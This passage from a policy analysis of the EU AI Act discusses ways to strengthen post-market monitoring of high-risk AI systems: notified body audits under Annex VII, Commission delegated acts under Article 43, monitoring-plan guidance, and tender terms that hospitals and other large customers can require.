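| Contracts between providers and customers | Live samples, outcome data, an alarm rule and an agreed response | No; possible today |
| Annex VII, point 4.4 | A notified body asks for a trial of the monitoring before it issues a certificate | No |
| Annex VII, point 5.3 | A notified body tests the system on recent cases during periodic audits | No, but the tests are optional |
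| Guidance on monitoring plans, Article 72(3) | A template with sample sizes and alarm rules | No; due by 2 September 2027, but not binding |
| A harmonised standard on accuracy | A common method for measuring accuracy over time | No, but the standards bodies have to finish it |
| Article 43(5) | The Commission makes tests during periodic audits compulsory | Yes, a delegated act |
| Article 43(6) | The Commission extends outside checks to hiring, credit and other Annex III uses | Yes, a delegated act |

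A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers that an existing law gives it. Adopting one takes much less time than amending the Act, though the European Parliament or the Council can block it.

Point 4.6 of Annex VII gives notified bodies another basis for extending audits of biometric systems. The certificate and its annexes must contain, "where applicable", the information needed to check the system while it is in use. A notified body could record the model's hash, the starting error rate and the alarm rule there. Point 4.6 doesn't apply to medical devices and other Annex I products, so the X-ray tool's notified body would have to find a basis in device law.

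Article 43(5) lets the Commission update Annexes VI and VII "in light of technical progress". In Annex VII, the Commission could change "may carry out additional tests" to "shall carry out additional tests" and cite cheap sequential tests as the progress that justifies it. A provider might object in court that a new duty is more than an update. The Commission could also try to amend Annex VI, on internal control, to require providers that assess themselves to set an alarm rule in advance.

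Under Article 43(6), the Commission may apply the Annex VII procedure "or parts thereof" to the seven areas that now use internal control. It could leave hiring tools free of outside assessment before sale but require periodic audits afterwards. The limited number of assessors could then focus on the period when degradation happens. This would need careful drafting, because point 5.3 allows tests only of systems that already have a certificate, which these tools wouldn't have. The Commission would also have to consider how well internal control has worked, and there will be little evidence about that until some time after December 2027.

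The guidance on monitoring plans will come sooner. If its template has fields for the sample size, the alarm rule and the smallest fall in accuracy that the rule can reliably detect, a market surveillance authority could quickly see that a plan with 20 cases a month is too weak. Providers could ignore the template, but they would then have to explain why their own plan was adequate.

Large customers don't have to wait for these changes. A hospital group buying an X-ray tool in 2027, for example, can require the weekly sample, the alarm rule and the version log in its tender, and choose the auditor itself.
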